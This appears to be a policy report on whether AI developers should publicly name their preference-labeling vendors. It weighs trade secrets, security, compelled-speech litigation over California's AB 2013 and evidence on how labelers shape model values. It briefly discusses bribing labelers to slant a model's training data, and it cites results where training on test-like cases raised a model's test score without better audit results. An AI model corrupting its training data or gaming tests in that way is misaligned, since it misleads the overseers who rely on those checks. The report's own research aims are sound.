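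Google's behavior in 2025 suggests that developers take this seriously. When Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI, Google quickly cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy, priorities and data. Other clients left too. Silva cites reports that Google had accounted for about $150 million of Scale's revenue, or around a fifth. But Google was protecting what Scale knew about its projects, since people already knew it was a Scale customer.

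The usual reply to the trade-secret objection is that rivals often know the vendors anyway. Silva's map came entirely from public sources. In April 2026, Nolan (2026) listed Meta among Mercor's customers in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. By July, Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that Mercor had lost Meta's business. Competitors can follow these relationships in the news almost month by month. They usually can't learn from the news which vendor works on which project or which subcontractors it uses, so the claim of secrecy is stronger for those details. A yearly company-wide list of vendors would reveal much less than a list for each project.

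Advocates of disclosure can also point to the business-focused developers that told Stanford's researchers more about their labelers than the largest companies did. This reply has limited force because AI21, the most open of them about actual labelers, was describing its own staff rather than an outside vendor.

#### Hackers, bribes and paperwork

Labeling vendors can hold a developer's unreleased prompts, test questions for new models, and instructions that reveal a model's weaknesses. A published list of vendors might show attackers where to look for this material. Mercor's breach in spring 2026 illustrates the potential harm. Nolan reports that a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that programmers use to connect applications to AI services. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According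 to unconfirmed reports, the breach may have exposed clients' datasets and information about their secret projects.

Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected by the attack, so the hackers didn't need a list of labeling vendors to get in. A list might still have helped them afterward. TeamPCP has said it wants to work with extortion gangs to go after the companies it hit, and a gang could use a list to pick out the victims that hold data from leading AI developers. Mercor's work for those developers was already well known. The objection is stronger for a small vendor that is little known outside the industry and may also have weaker security.

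Another worry is that people will target the labelers. Someone who wanted to slant a model could try to bribe them, and someone angry about a chatbot's politics could harass them. Casper and colleagues want developers to secure important training runs against malicious evaluators. A small workforce would be the easiest to influence. About 50 people produced most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, so a few of them acting together could have changed what a model learned about harm from those data.

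Naming vendors would not identify these people, though, and the large labeling platforms already advertise for workers, so a person who wants to corrupt the data can apply for the job. A developer most needs to protect the link between particular labelers and a particular project. A vendor's name doesn't reveal that link, but a very detailed description of a workforce, such as "twelve Icelandic-speaking tax lawyers," could, because so few people fit it.

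A full account of everyone who labeled data for a model would take a lot of work and soon be out of date, because labeling projects are short and workers move between platforms. Listing direct vendors should be easy, since a developer has to know whom it pays. Identifying those further down the chain is harder because only the vendors have the information. Stanford's index avoids much of the problem by asking only for the five largest sources. But this cutoff may leave out a small team whose judgments about harm matter more than their volume suggests.

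#### Compelled speech and trade secrets in court

In the United States, a naming law would also face constitutional objections like those in xAI's challenge to California's AB 2013. xAI called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

Part of xAI's case rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that trade secrets can count as property. To qualify, information generally has to be valuable because the public doesn't know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A vendor relationship that newspapers have reported would probably fail this test, while one that the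 developer had kept hidden might pass. The owner's expectations when it created the secret also matter. This helps xAI, because AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, before the law existed. A naming law that applied only to future contracts would avoid that difficulty.

The other main part rests on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, including speech by companies. Under the Supreme Court case *Zauderer*, the government may generally require disclosure of "purely factual and non-controversial information", and courts review such requirements leniently. xAI wants courts to limit this rule to disclosures that prevent misleading advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this limit could endanger disclosure laws in finance, health and environmental protection as well.

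xAI lost the first round. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports the ruling, and Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes from it. The court accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but found that xAI had made its case in terms too general and abstract to succeed. A developer that could point to a specific, well-hidden vendor might do better. Sokhansanj had noted before the ruling that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted disclosures under the law, which made it harder for xAI to argue that complying would destroy anything valuable. OpenAI's was especially general, however, so its example doesn't tell us much about a law that required names.

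On November 18, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the ruling. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision by November 28. California says the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. According to a July brief in *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), training-data disclosures are commercial speech and *Zauderer* should apply.

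A vendor's name is factual information, so a law requiring companies to disclose it has a reasonable claim to lenient review. But the strength of that claim could depend heavily on the reasons legislators give for the law. xAI suggests that concern about biased AI partly motivated AB 2013, and that this makes the required disclosures politically controversial. Sokhansanj points out that the statute doesn't require companies to disclose anything about bias. If a legislature required disclosure of labelers' backgrounds because they might influence a chatbot's values, a company could argue with more justification that the state was forcing it into a political dispute. A naming law would be easier to defend if legislators wanted the names to enforce wage laws.

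Courts may also treat information about suppliers differently from information about a company's own operations. In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* explains. Indirect emissions come largely from suppliers and customers, so a vendor list looks a little more like the part the court blocked. The two are only loosely similar, because a company has to estimate its indirect emissions but can copy its vendors' names from its invoices. A compelled-speech challenge has also succeeded against part of the US conflict minerals rule, which concerns suppliers.

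Some of these objections would be much weaker if developers gave the names to an auditor or regulator instead of the public. Casper and colleagues recommend private disclosure to auditors where publication would reveal too much. California's SB 53, a separate law on AI safety, lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Private disclosure could work for an agency that enforces wage law, but it would not help a labeler who wants to know whose model she is training or a union deciding which company to picket.

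### Publishing the judgments instead

Another view is that people concerned about a model's values should ask the developer to publish its rules, the makeup of its workforce and the rate at which labelers disagreed, rather than names. This is because the developer writes the labeling instructions, picks the examples, decides which labelers to keep and chooses how to combine their answers. Supporters of naming also want a description of the workforce, but they want the list of vendors as well.

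Much of the reasoning comes from Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), though it doesn't discuss vendor lists. Coyne distinguishes three roles a developer might give its labelers. Under *extension*, labelers apply the developer's views to cases it has no time to judge itself, so the developer can overrule any answer it dislikes. Under *evidence*, labelers tell the developer something it doesn't know about the facts or about what a community thinks. Under *authority*, labelers decide on behalf of the public, and the developer should accept their decision even if it disagrees.

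These differences affect how labelers should judge answers to the chatbot user who asks about withholding rent. If their job is to extend the developer's views, they should pick the answer that fits company policy. If they are supplying evidence, a housing lawyer's opinion on the legal risks should count for more than a passerby's. Whether a chatbot should give frank advice on a landlord-tenant dispute is also partly political, and one might want a representative group to decide it.

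Each role calls for different labelers. The last column below, an inference from Coyne's account, lists what an outsider would most need to see for each role.

| Role of the labelers | Whom the developer should hire | What an outsider would most need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's views | People who judge as the developer would | The instructions |
| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Qualifications and rates of agreement |
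| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or good judges of opinion | Makeup of the workforce and the spread of answers |
| Decide with authority | A random or representative group | How the developer chose them, and whether it overruled them |

The vendor's name doesn't appear anywhere in that column. It could help someone check the answers, but it isn't one of them.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, partly because OpenAI's researchers tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant was closer to evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement. But they kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the workers' independent judgment.

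Research on other kinds of labeling also finds that clients have a large influence on the labels. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) studied outsourced data work in Venezuela and Argentina through task instructions, interviews and observations. It found that clients used instructions to impose their own interpretation of the data, and that poverty left workers little choice but to obey. Among other things, it proposes that clients make the worldviews in their instructions explicit. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, likewise found that people higher up imposed categories that strongly shaped workers' judgments. Sorting images leaves less room for moral opinion than comparing two answers about rent, so these findings may not fully apply to preference data.

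How a developer handles labels can matter as much as whom it hired to produce them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that labelers often answer without holding a real opinion, or make one up on the spot. In their analysis of two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Two developers could buy the same labels from the same vendor, filter them differently and end up with noticeably different ideas of harm. An outsider could not detect this from the vendor's name or a description of its workforce.

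These results also complicate the demand for disagreement rates. A rate of 30 percent might reflect careless labelers, unclear instructions or a real division of opinion. Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when labelers are supposed to represent a varied public, since such a public is likely to disagree. He also criticizes instructions that ask only for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers, because labelers can't tell whether to use their own idea of harm, the company's or the community's. Readers can therefore learn little from a disagreement rate without also seeing the instructions.

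*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that disclosure along these lines is possible. It collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The paper includes the exact instructions, which asked people to follow their own opinions rather than an external rubric, and reports a median of 67 comparisons per participant. That is far more than any large developer has disclosed about the preference data behind a current flagship model. Yet the paper describes the firm that hired the participants only as "a machine learning data labeling platform". A researcher could learn a lot about whose values are in the data, but a labor inspector couldn't tell which firm to investigate.

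Relying on this approach has two serious problems. It depends on developers describing their own practices honestly, and outsiders would struggle to check a workforce description without knowing which firm to ask. It also requires information more sensitive than a vendor's name, and a company that won't publish the name is unlikely to volunteer its labeling instructions.

### Could a vendor list shift the blame?

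People who would rather publish the judgments have another reason to be wary of vendor lists, because a developer can use them to shift responsibility to its vendors. If its chatbot gives slanted answers about abortion, for example, the developer could blame a subcontractor's careless raters, even though the developer wrote the instructions and accepted the data.

Coyne calls one version of this "responsibility laundering". A developer tells the public that it relied on independent experts or community representatives, but in practice it picks labelers who agree with it and overrules those who don't. The labelers then appear to bear some of the responsibility for harmful answers, although the developer has kept nearly all the control. A long and diverse list of vendors could make the developer's claim more convincing.

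Silva's account of the court cases lends this some support on the labor side. When data workers sued, Google and Meta pointed to the vendors, so the vendor's identity was part of the defense. But those workers already knew who both the vendor and the client were, and they could take the client to court only because they knew. Karri Lybeck, a trade union adviser whom Silva quotes, expects there will always be another intermediary as long as big technology companies want one, and would hold those companies responsible for how the workers are treated.

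The effect of disclosure probably depends on its form. A bare list of vendors makes it easy to blame the vendors. Also disclosing the price the developer paid, the deadlines it set and the instructions it wrote would make it harder for the developer to shift blame onto vendors and their workers, but it would also raise every trade-secret objection.

### The questions that divide them

Much of this disagreement comes down to matters of fact, and evidence from AI or from other industries can help with most of them.

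1. **Does a labeler's identity affect the model?** The answer decides whether a description of the workforce tells users something about the product or only about working conditions. Researchers can test this by giving different groups of labelers the same task.
2. **Does disclosure change what companies do?** Labor groups expect exposure to improve conduct. Opponents expect companies to hire more compliance staff and write more boilerplate. Laws on conflict minerals and modern slavery have been running long enough to show which happened in other supply chains.
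3. **Do names achieve more than a written account?** The case for a vendor list depends on people being able to use a name to find a workplace, check a claim or contact a union. Companies in other industries have published supplier lists, so researchers can look for these effects.
4. **Who would act on the names?** A union, a labor inspector or a worker's lawyer could use them in a dispute about pay. It is harder to think of anyone who could use a vendor's name to make a developer change what its model has learned about harm.

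## Does it matter who does the labeling?

People from different countries and backgrounds often judge the same AI answer differently, but models trained on their judgments may still behave alike. The differences may cancel out when a developer pools thousands of labels, or detailed instructions may stop labelers from acting on them. Most studies measure only how much raters disagree, but a few recent ones have trained models on different groups' judgments and compared the results.

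### How much raters disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Participants chose what to talk about, though the researchers asked them to bring up their values or something controversial in some conversations. The participants scored each answer from 1 to 100, with no rules about what made an answer good.

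The ranking of the models depended on who scored them. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral-7B rose seven places among participants in Africa, Llama-7B fell seven in Asia, and PaLM 2 fell four in the United States. Some of this is probably chance, since random groups of 100 participants also ranked the leading models quite differently. The choice of subject may also explain some of it, since a model's rank varied by subject and different groups raised somewhat different subjects. But people still disagreed when they asked the same question, such as whether God exists.

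Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew panels of participants, let each panel pick the model it scored highest, and checked how well that model suited other people. In the American sample, panels of 100 men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Panels of 100 White participants picked models that suited the average American well enough but suited non-White participants less well. Small panels risked choosing poorly whatever their makeup, so the number of labelers is worth disclosing too. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others.

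Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had every rater judge the same 350 conversations, so differences in subject matter couldn't explain their disagreements. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers kept the ratings of 104 Americans of varied ages and ethnic groups, and found that some demographic traits affected views of safety more than others. The in-house experts who write the rating guidelines disagreed with the majority of these raters on 34 percent of the conversations. In nearly all of those cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Readers can't learn from a list of vendors whose judgment a developer uses when experts and raters disagree.

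Studies of other labeling tasks disagree about how much annotators' demographics explain their labels. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reviews several of them. Pei and Jurgens found that ratings of offensiveness and politeness differed systematically by the rater's age, gender, race and education. Deng and colleagues found that such traits explained only a limited part of the variation in eight datasets. The method of analysis can also change the conclusion. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics didn't help a model predict annotators' labels, but *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reached a different conclusion from the same dataset.

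Demographics can also have a small effect on labels overall but a large effect for one group. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the tweets themselves accounted for 92 percent of the variation in labels for sexist tweets, and demographics and unexplained error together accounted for the other 8 percent. Yet annotators from Africa had only about 6 percent of the comparison group's odds of calling a tweet sexist. That difference would greatly affect the labels from a vendor that recruited mostly in African countries.

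Demographics also show what people value only indirectly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that demographics had relatively little influence on individuals' labels, and it cites work by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes directly related to the task mattered more. A developer could report every labeler's age, gender and country without reporting whether they think a chatbot should discuss withholding rent.

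### Which differences survive training

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether these differences affect a model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

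The researchers then trained separate versions of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers. The researchers also varied how they collected and processed the ratings, so the effect of these technical choices can be compared with the effect of who did the rating.

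| What the researchers changed | Effect on the trained models' scores |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 less toxic |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | 0.049 more emotionally aware |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | 0.046 more emotionally aware |
| A five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no one | 0.044 less toxic |
| All ratings instead of a majority vote | 0.084 less toxic |
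| All ratings instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 less toxic |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 less toxic |

The group differences remained after training, at about 3 to 5 percentage points, and were consistent across the seven models. But switching from male to female raters changed toxicity slightly less than switching from a two-point to a five-point scale. Discarding every answer on which raters disagreed had almost six times the effect. Some of that effect may be due to having less data, because raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers. The developer decides whether to discard those answers after the vendor has delivered the labels.

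Conservatives and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. One plausible explanation is that if raters already consider an ordinary answer emotionally aware, training on their ratings changes the model less. This would also explain why men, who saw less toxicity, produced slightly more toxic models. The models' toxicity was scored by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the men might not have agreed with its scores.

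This is the best available evidence that the makeup of a workforce can change a model, but it comes from fairly small models and one subject on which groups are especially likely to differ. Ratings also varied a lot within each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) covers more countries. It trains reward models on the choices of PRISM participants from seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel. One of its methods first filters out choices that aren't specific to the country, on the reasonable assumption that people in different countries share many preferences about chatbots.

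### The answers labelers get to choose from

Labelers can only choose among the answers they are shown, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* provides strong evidence that this limits their influence. Its researchers surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries, asking them to choose among answers written to express different values, such as tradition or individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

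Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he is struggling with a loss. A religious labeler might prefer an answer that mentions faith, while a secular labeler might prefer one that doesn't. If the model produces two secular answers, both labelers may pick the warmer one, and the data won't show their disagreement about religion.

To measure the effect on training, the researchers replaced human labelers with an AI judge. It relabeled PRISM conversations by always choosing the answer that better fit one value, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. The judge favored that value far more consistently than any human workforce would, but when the answers came from ordinary sampling, the trained models barely changed. They expressed the value better than the original models about as often as chance would predict.

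The researchers then generated the answers differently, by asking a model for four at once that represented diverse values. Models fine-tuned on the judge's choices among these answers won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same judge also scored the results, so the percentages may be slightly too high, but the contrast is large.

A developer that wants efficient data on a quality such as clarity has no particular reason to show labelers answers that express different values, so replacing all of its labelers might change very little. Replacing them could matter much more if the developer asked labelers to choose between a religious answer and a secular one.

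### What models learn before anyone compares answers

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on immigration, abortion and nine other topics throughout training. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on example conversations, a stage that usually comes before preference training. The models' stances shifted quickly. With one collection of examples, the probability that a small Llama model took a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, while another collection made the model more supportive of immigration.

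Preference training on two popular datasets, including Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, then shifted stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no average stance moved by more than 0.13 on one of the datasets, but less so for climate change, where one method raised support by 0.27. They also found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually differed more in style and length than in values, which fits the Community Alignment results.

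When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers took opposite stances, DPO raised the same Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in standard RLHF, hardly changed it because it penalizes straying from the starting model. Loosening the penalty allowed larger shifts. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post in which Engels and colleagues found that the earlier fine-tuning stage also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini.

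So labelers who write example answers may have more influence on values than those who choose between answers. But neither set of examples in this experiment came from paid labelers. One consisted of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5 and the other was synthetic, so the values in them came largely from other AI models.

The reward model has a starting point of its own, too. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They looked for the word each one scored highest in answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. One developer had trained reward models on both Llama and Gemma using the same preference data. The Llama version favored "Freedom" and the Gemma version favored "Love". Across all ten, the difference in how they ranked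 words about achievement and relationships was of medium size, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. (Cohen's d is a gap between averages divided by the typical spread.)

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from different starting models, using identical data and settings. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, and that many weren't enough for a third starting model, Qwen. The researchers trained only small models and mostly examined single-word answers. Still, the reward models had different values even though the same people labeled the data, which limits what anyone can infer about a model's values from a description of its labelers.

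### Labels follow detailed instructions

If labelers simply apply the developer's rules, their own values should matter less. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested this in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), using 60 annotators and 200 Twitter posts. They randomly split the annotators into three groups of 20 and asked everyone to mark each post as hateful or not. One group got the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Another got detailed guidelines to apply, and the third got a short definition of hate speech.

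The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Agreement was 0.20 among annotators who gave their personal opinions and 0.78 among those with detailed guidelines. It was only 0.15 among those with the short definition, which did no better than asking for opinions.

This experiment is small and concerns hate speech, not chatbot answers, but random assignment makes it good evidence that the instructions caused the difference. It also shows why the length and detail of instructions matter. A developer that asks labelers to choose the "less harmful" answer and explains the term in only a sentence or two is probably still collecting their personal opinions.

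Detailed rules don't entirely remove labelers' views. Röttger and colleagues note that guidelines always have gaps, which annotators fill with their own judgment, and they cite work in which targeted prompts reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. They still think written rules help accountability, because people can read and challenge the belief the rules express. The developer has to publish the rules for people to do this.

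Instructions can influence labelers in unintended ways. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, about 73 percent of the examples in the instructions followed one common pattern, as did about 61 percent of the workers' questions. In one dataset, about 36 percent of the example questions asked for the name of a person or thing, compared with nearly 60 percent of the workers' questions. The paper also compared questions written with and without examples for two of the tasks, and the pattern was much less common without them.

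These percentages come from people writing questions, so they don't carry over to preference data, where labelers choose between answers. They are more relevant to labelers who write prompts, ideal answers or rubrics. If every sample answer about housing ends by recommending a lawyer, labelers in Manila and Manchester may both end theirs the same way. Parmar and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive to such patterns, so the effect on a current leading model could be smaller.

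Developers can also choose labelers who already agree with them, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. In an earlier project that Coyne describes, researchers trained labelers with instructions and about 100 of the researchers' own comparisons. Another project defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". After such selection and training, workforces in different countries may label in much the same way.

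### How much human labelers still decide

Developers now use AI feedback, rubrics and constitutions for some of the decisions that labelers used to make. For example, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution directly in training, to generate synthetic data and to rank responses.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's main, general-access models and states that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it.

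Kutasov and colleagues (2026) show in *Teaching Claude Why* that this kind of material can change behavior. In experiments on older Claude models, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the model's test score but not its results in separate audits. Producing documents and stories doesn't require anyone to choose between two answers, so a developer can teach a model some values without buying human comparisons.

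By guiding an AI labeler, a small group of people can also now affect far more labels than it could produce by hand. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared several ways of labeling preference data against a set of trusted human labels. An AI labeler with human guidance matched those labels better than an AI working alone or a fresh round of purely human annotation.

Paid comparisons therefore probably account for a smaller share of a model's values than they did in 2022, though developers don't publish figures that would show how much smaller. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 still described crowd workers choosing preferred answers. Vendors' continued revenue growth is weak evidence that labelers' moral views still matter, because much of that money pays for professional skills such as law and programming.

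Labelers' past choices may also influence the AI judges, just as Mixtral's labelers may have influenced IBM's Granite. A list that covers only the newest model's vendors would leave out those earlier labelers.

### Two workforces and a question about rent

In an invented example, a developer buys preference labels from two vendors on whether its chatbot should answer the question about withholding rent. Workforce 1 prefers the refusal 70 percent of the time, and workforce 2 prefers it 40 percent. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that the standard method treats each label as a random draw from one population. Only the pooled percentage therefore matters.

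Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the refusal's score and the frank answer's score is

gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of labels that favor the refusal. If workforce 1 supplies a share s of the labels, then p = 0.4 + 0.3s. The gap is zero when p is one half, which happens when s is one third.

The next step is reinforcement learning. Christian and colleagues give a formula for the result that this training approximates. With only two possible answers, it comes to

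odds of refusing after training = odds before training × exp(β × gap)

where β is larger when the developer lets the model move further from its starting point. If β is 1 and the model starts out refusing half the time, it ends up refusing exactly as often as the labelers preferred. A higher β exaggerates the majority's preference. The last column below uses a β of 5 and the same starting point.

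| Workforce 1's share of the labels | Labels favoring the refusal | Reward gap | How often the trained model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 0.85 | 99% |
| Half | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |
| One third | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |

A developer could move from one of the two middle rows to the other by shifting some work between two existing contracts, without changing its published list of vendors.

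The starting model also matters. If it refused only 10 percent of the time before training, the equal mix would raise that to about 23 percent, compared with 73 percent in the table, even though the labelers and the reward gap are the same.

Suppose the developer adds a rule to the instructions that labelers must always prefer the answer that declines to give legal advice. If both workforces follow it 95 percent of the time, the gap is 2.94 whichever vendor supplies the labels. Their original disagreement would have decided the outcome without the rule, but now it has no effect.

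AI feedback can have much the same effect. If an AI judge supplies 80 percent of the labels and prefers the frank answer nine times out of ten, the gap is −1.27 when workforce 1 provides the rest and −1.66 when workforce 2 does. The model learns to favor the frank answer in both cases.

In real training, a reward model learns from many prompts at once, and conflicting labels don't always average out neatly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models irrelevant cues such as text format. If two workforces disagree about rent, a model trained on both sets of labels might learn to prefer answers with bullet points.

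A reader couldn't predict any of these outcomes from the names of the two vendors alone. The reader would also need to know each vendor's share of the labels on this kind of question, the instructions, how many of the labels came from an AI judge, and how each workforce tends to judge questions about tenants' rights. A developer can learn how each workforce judges these questions from its own data, but an outsider usually can't.

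## What conflict minerals disclosure changed

Neither the EU's training-data summary requirement nor California's AB 2013 clearly makes AI developers name their labeling vendors, so evidence on what a naming law might do has to come from other industries. One of the longest tests is Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law that mostly deals with banks and financial markets. Since 2014, it has required publicly traded companies to report whether certain metals in their products could have come from mines that fund armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

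In both supply chains, a famous company buys at one end, poorly paid people work at the other, and the public has never heard of most of the firms in between. But tin from a militia-controlled mine makes the same solder as any other tin, so the minerals rule is evidence only about conditions in a supply chain and has no bearing on accountability for labelers' judgments.

### What companies have to file

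The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2012. The rule covers tantalum, used in the capacitors in phones and computers; tin, used in solder; tungsten, used in drill bits and cutting tools; and gold. The "covered countries" are the DRC and its nine neighbors.

Congress also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, to study whether the rule worked. The last of its reports under that order, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), describes a process with four steps:

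1. A company checks whether it makes a product, or pays another firm to make one, that needs any of the four minerals to work or to be manufactured. If not, it has nothing to file.
2. It conducts a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by asking its suppliers where their minerals come from. The SEC didn't prescribe a method but required good faith.
3. If the minerals may have come from a covered country, and not from scrap or recycling, the company must carry out due diligence. It tries to trace the minerals back along the chain and learn whether they benefited armed groups.
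4. By the end of May each year it files a short Form SD. If it still has reason to think that the minerals may come from a covered country, it adds a conflict minerals report.

The original rule required this report to describe any products that the company had not found to be "DRC conflict free". The company also had to name the smelters and refiners that processed the minerals in those products, and say what it knew about the country and mine the minerals came from. A company that called its products conflict free needed an independent audit.

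The rule does not stop a company from buying minerals that fund a militia, as long as it reports what it knows. The consequences were supposed to come from the people who read the reports. One of the law's Senate backers said it would help American consumers and investors make more informed decisions. A 2014 executive order allowed sanctions against companies complicit in threatening the DRC's peace, but *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains* (Maciá, 2023) found that the government had not used them against any company at the buying end of the supply chain.

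### The label the court struck down

A trade group challenged the rule in *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. In April 2014, weeks before the first reports were due, a federal appeals court upheld most of the rule but struck down one part. It held that under the First Amendment, the government could not force companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

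The court reaffirmed that view in 2015 and gave a reason that could matter for other disclosure laws. Congress had reasoned that forced disclosure would cut armed groups' income and thereby ease the humanitarian crisis. In a passage that Maciá quotes, the judges called this idea "entirely unproven" and said it "rests on pure speculation".

The duty to list smelters survived in court, so a law requiring AI developers to list their vendors might too. But if the law's stated purpose were to improve chatbots' values, a court could ask for evidence that listing vendors would do that, and so far there is very little.

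Enforcement of the minerals rule weakened after the case ended. In April 2017 SEC staff announced that they would not recommend action against companies that only described their country-of-origin inquiry. Michael Piwowar, the acting chairman, wrote that it was "difficult to conceive of a circumstance" that would favor enforcing the due diligence requirement. The staff's position doesn't bind the commission, which could still bring a case, but in practice the conflict minerals report and its list of smelters have been close to voluntary since then.

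The rule was still in this odd state in May 2026. Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports no notable change since 2017. Companies still had to make a good-faith effort to find their minerals' country of origin and file a Form SD, and the staff's promise about due diligence remained in effect.

Many companies still do more than they have to. Xylem, for instance, filed a full conflict minerals report for 2025. GAO estimated that 94 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 performed due diligence. In *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation*, Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) found that 554 of 1,223 companies (about 45 percent) provided smelter lists in 2016, before the staff's announcement, and 512 of 1,119 (about 46 percent) did in 2018, after it.

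One person in the industry told GAO that companies keep reporting because of market pressure and the fear of losing business. By 2017 they had also built the questionnaires and supplier databases, so another year's report cost less than the first. The legal duty was strict for only a few years, but at least the companies that had already started reporting seem to have made it a lasting habit.

### Reports that said very little

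In the first year, 1,321 companies filed. After asking their suppliers, an estimated 67 percent still could not determine whether their minerals might have come from the covered countries. Kim and Davis (2016) and other researchers documented how little most companies knew that year. Baik and colleagues cite Kim and Davis when they say that long supply chains make the information hard to get.

More companies now reach at least a preliminary view of where their minerals come from. Most figures in the table below come from the 2024 report. The last column, which counts only companies that went on to due diligence, also draws on GAO (2016) for the 2015 filings, GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021) for 2020, and GAO's *Conflict Minerals* report on the 2022 filings.

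| Filing year | Companies that filed | Reached a preliminary view of origin | Could not determine origin after due diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,283 | 49% | 67% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 58% | 44% |
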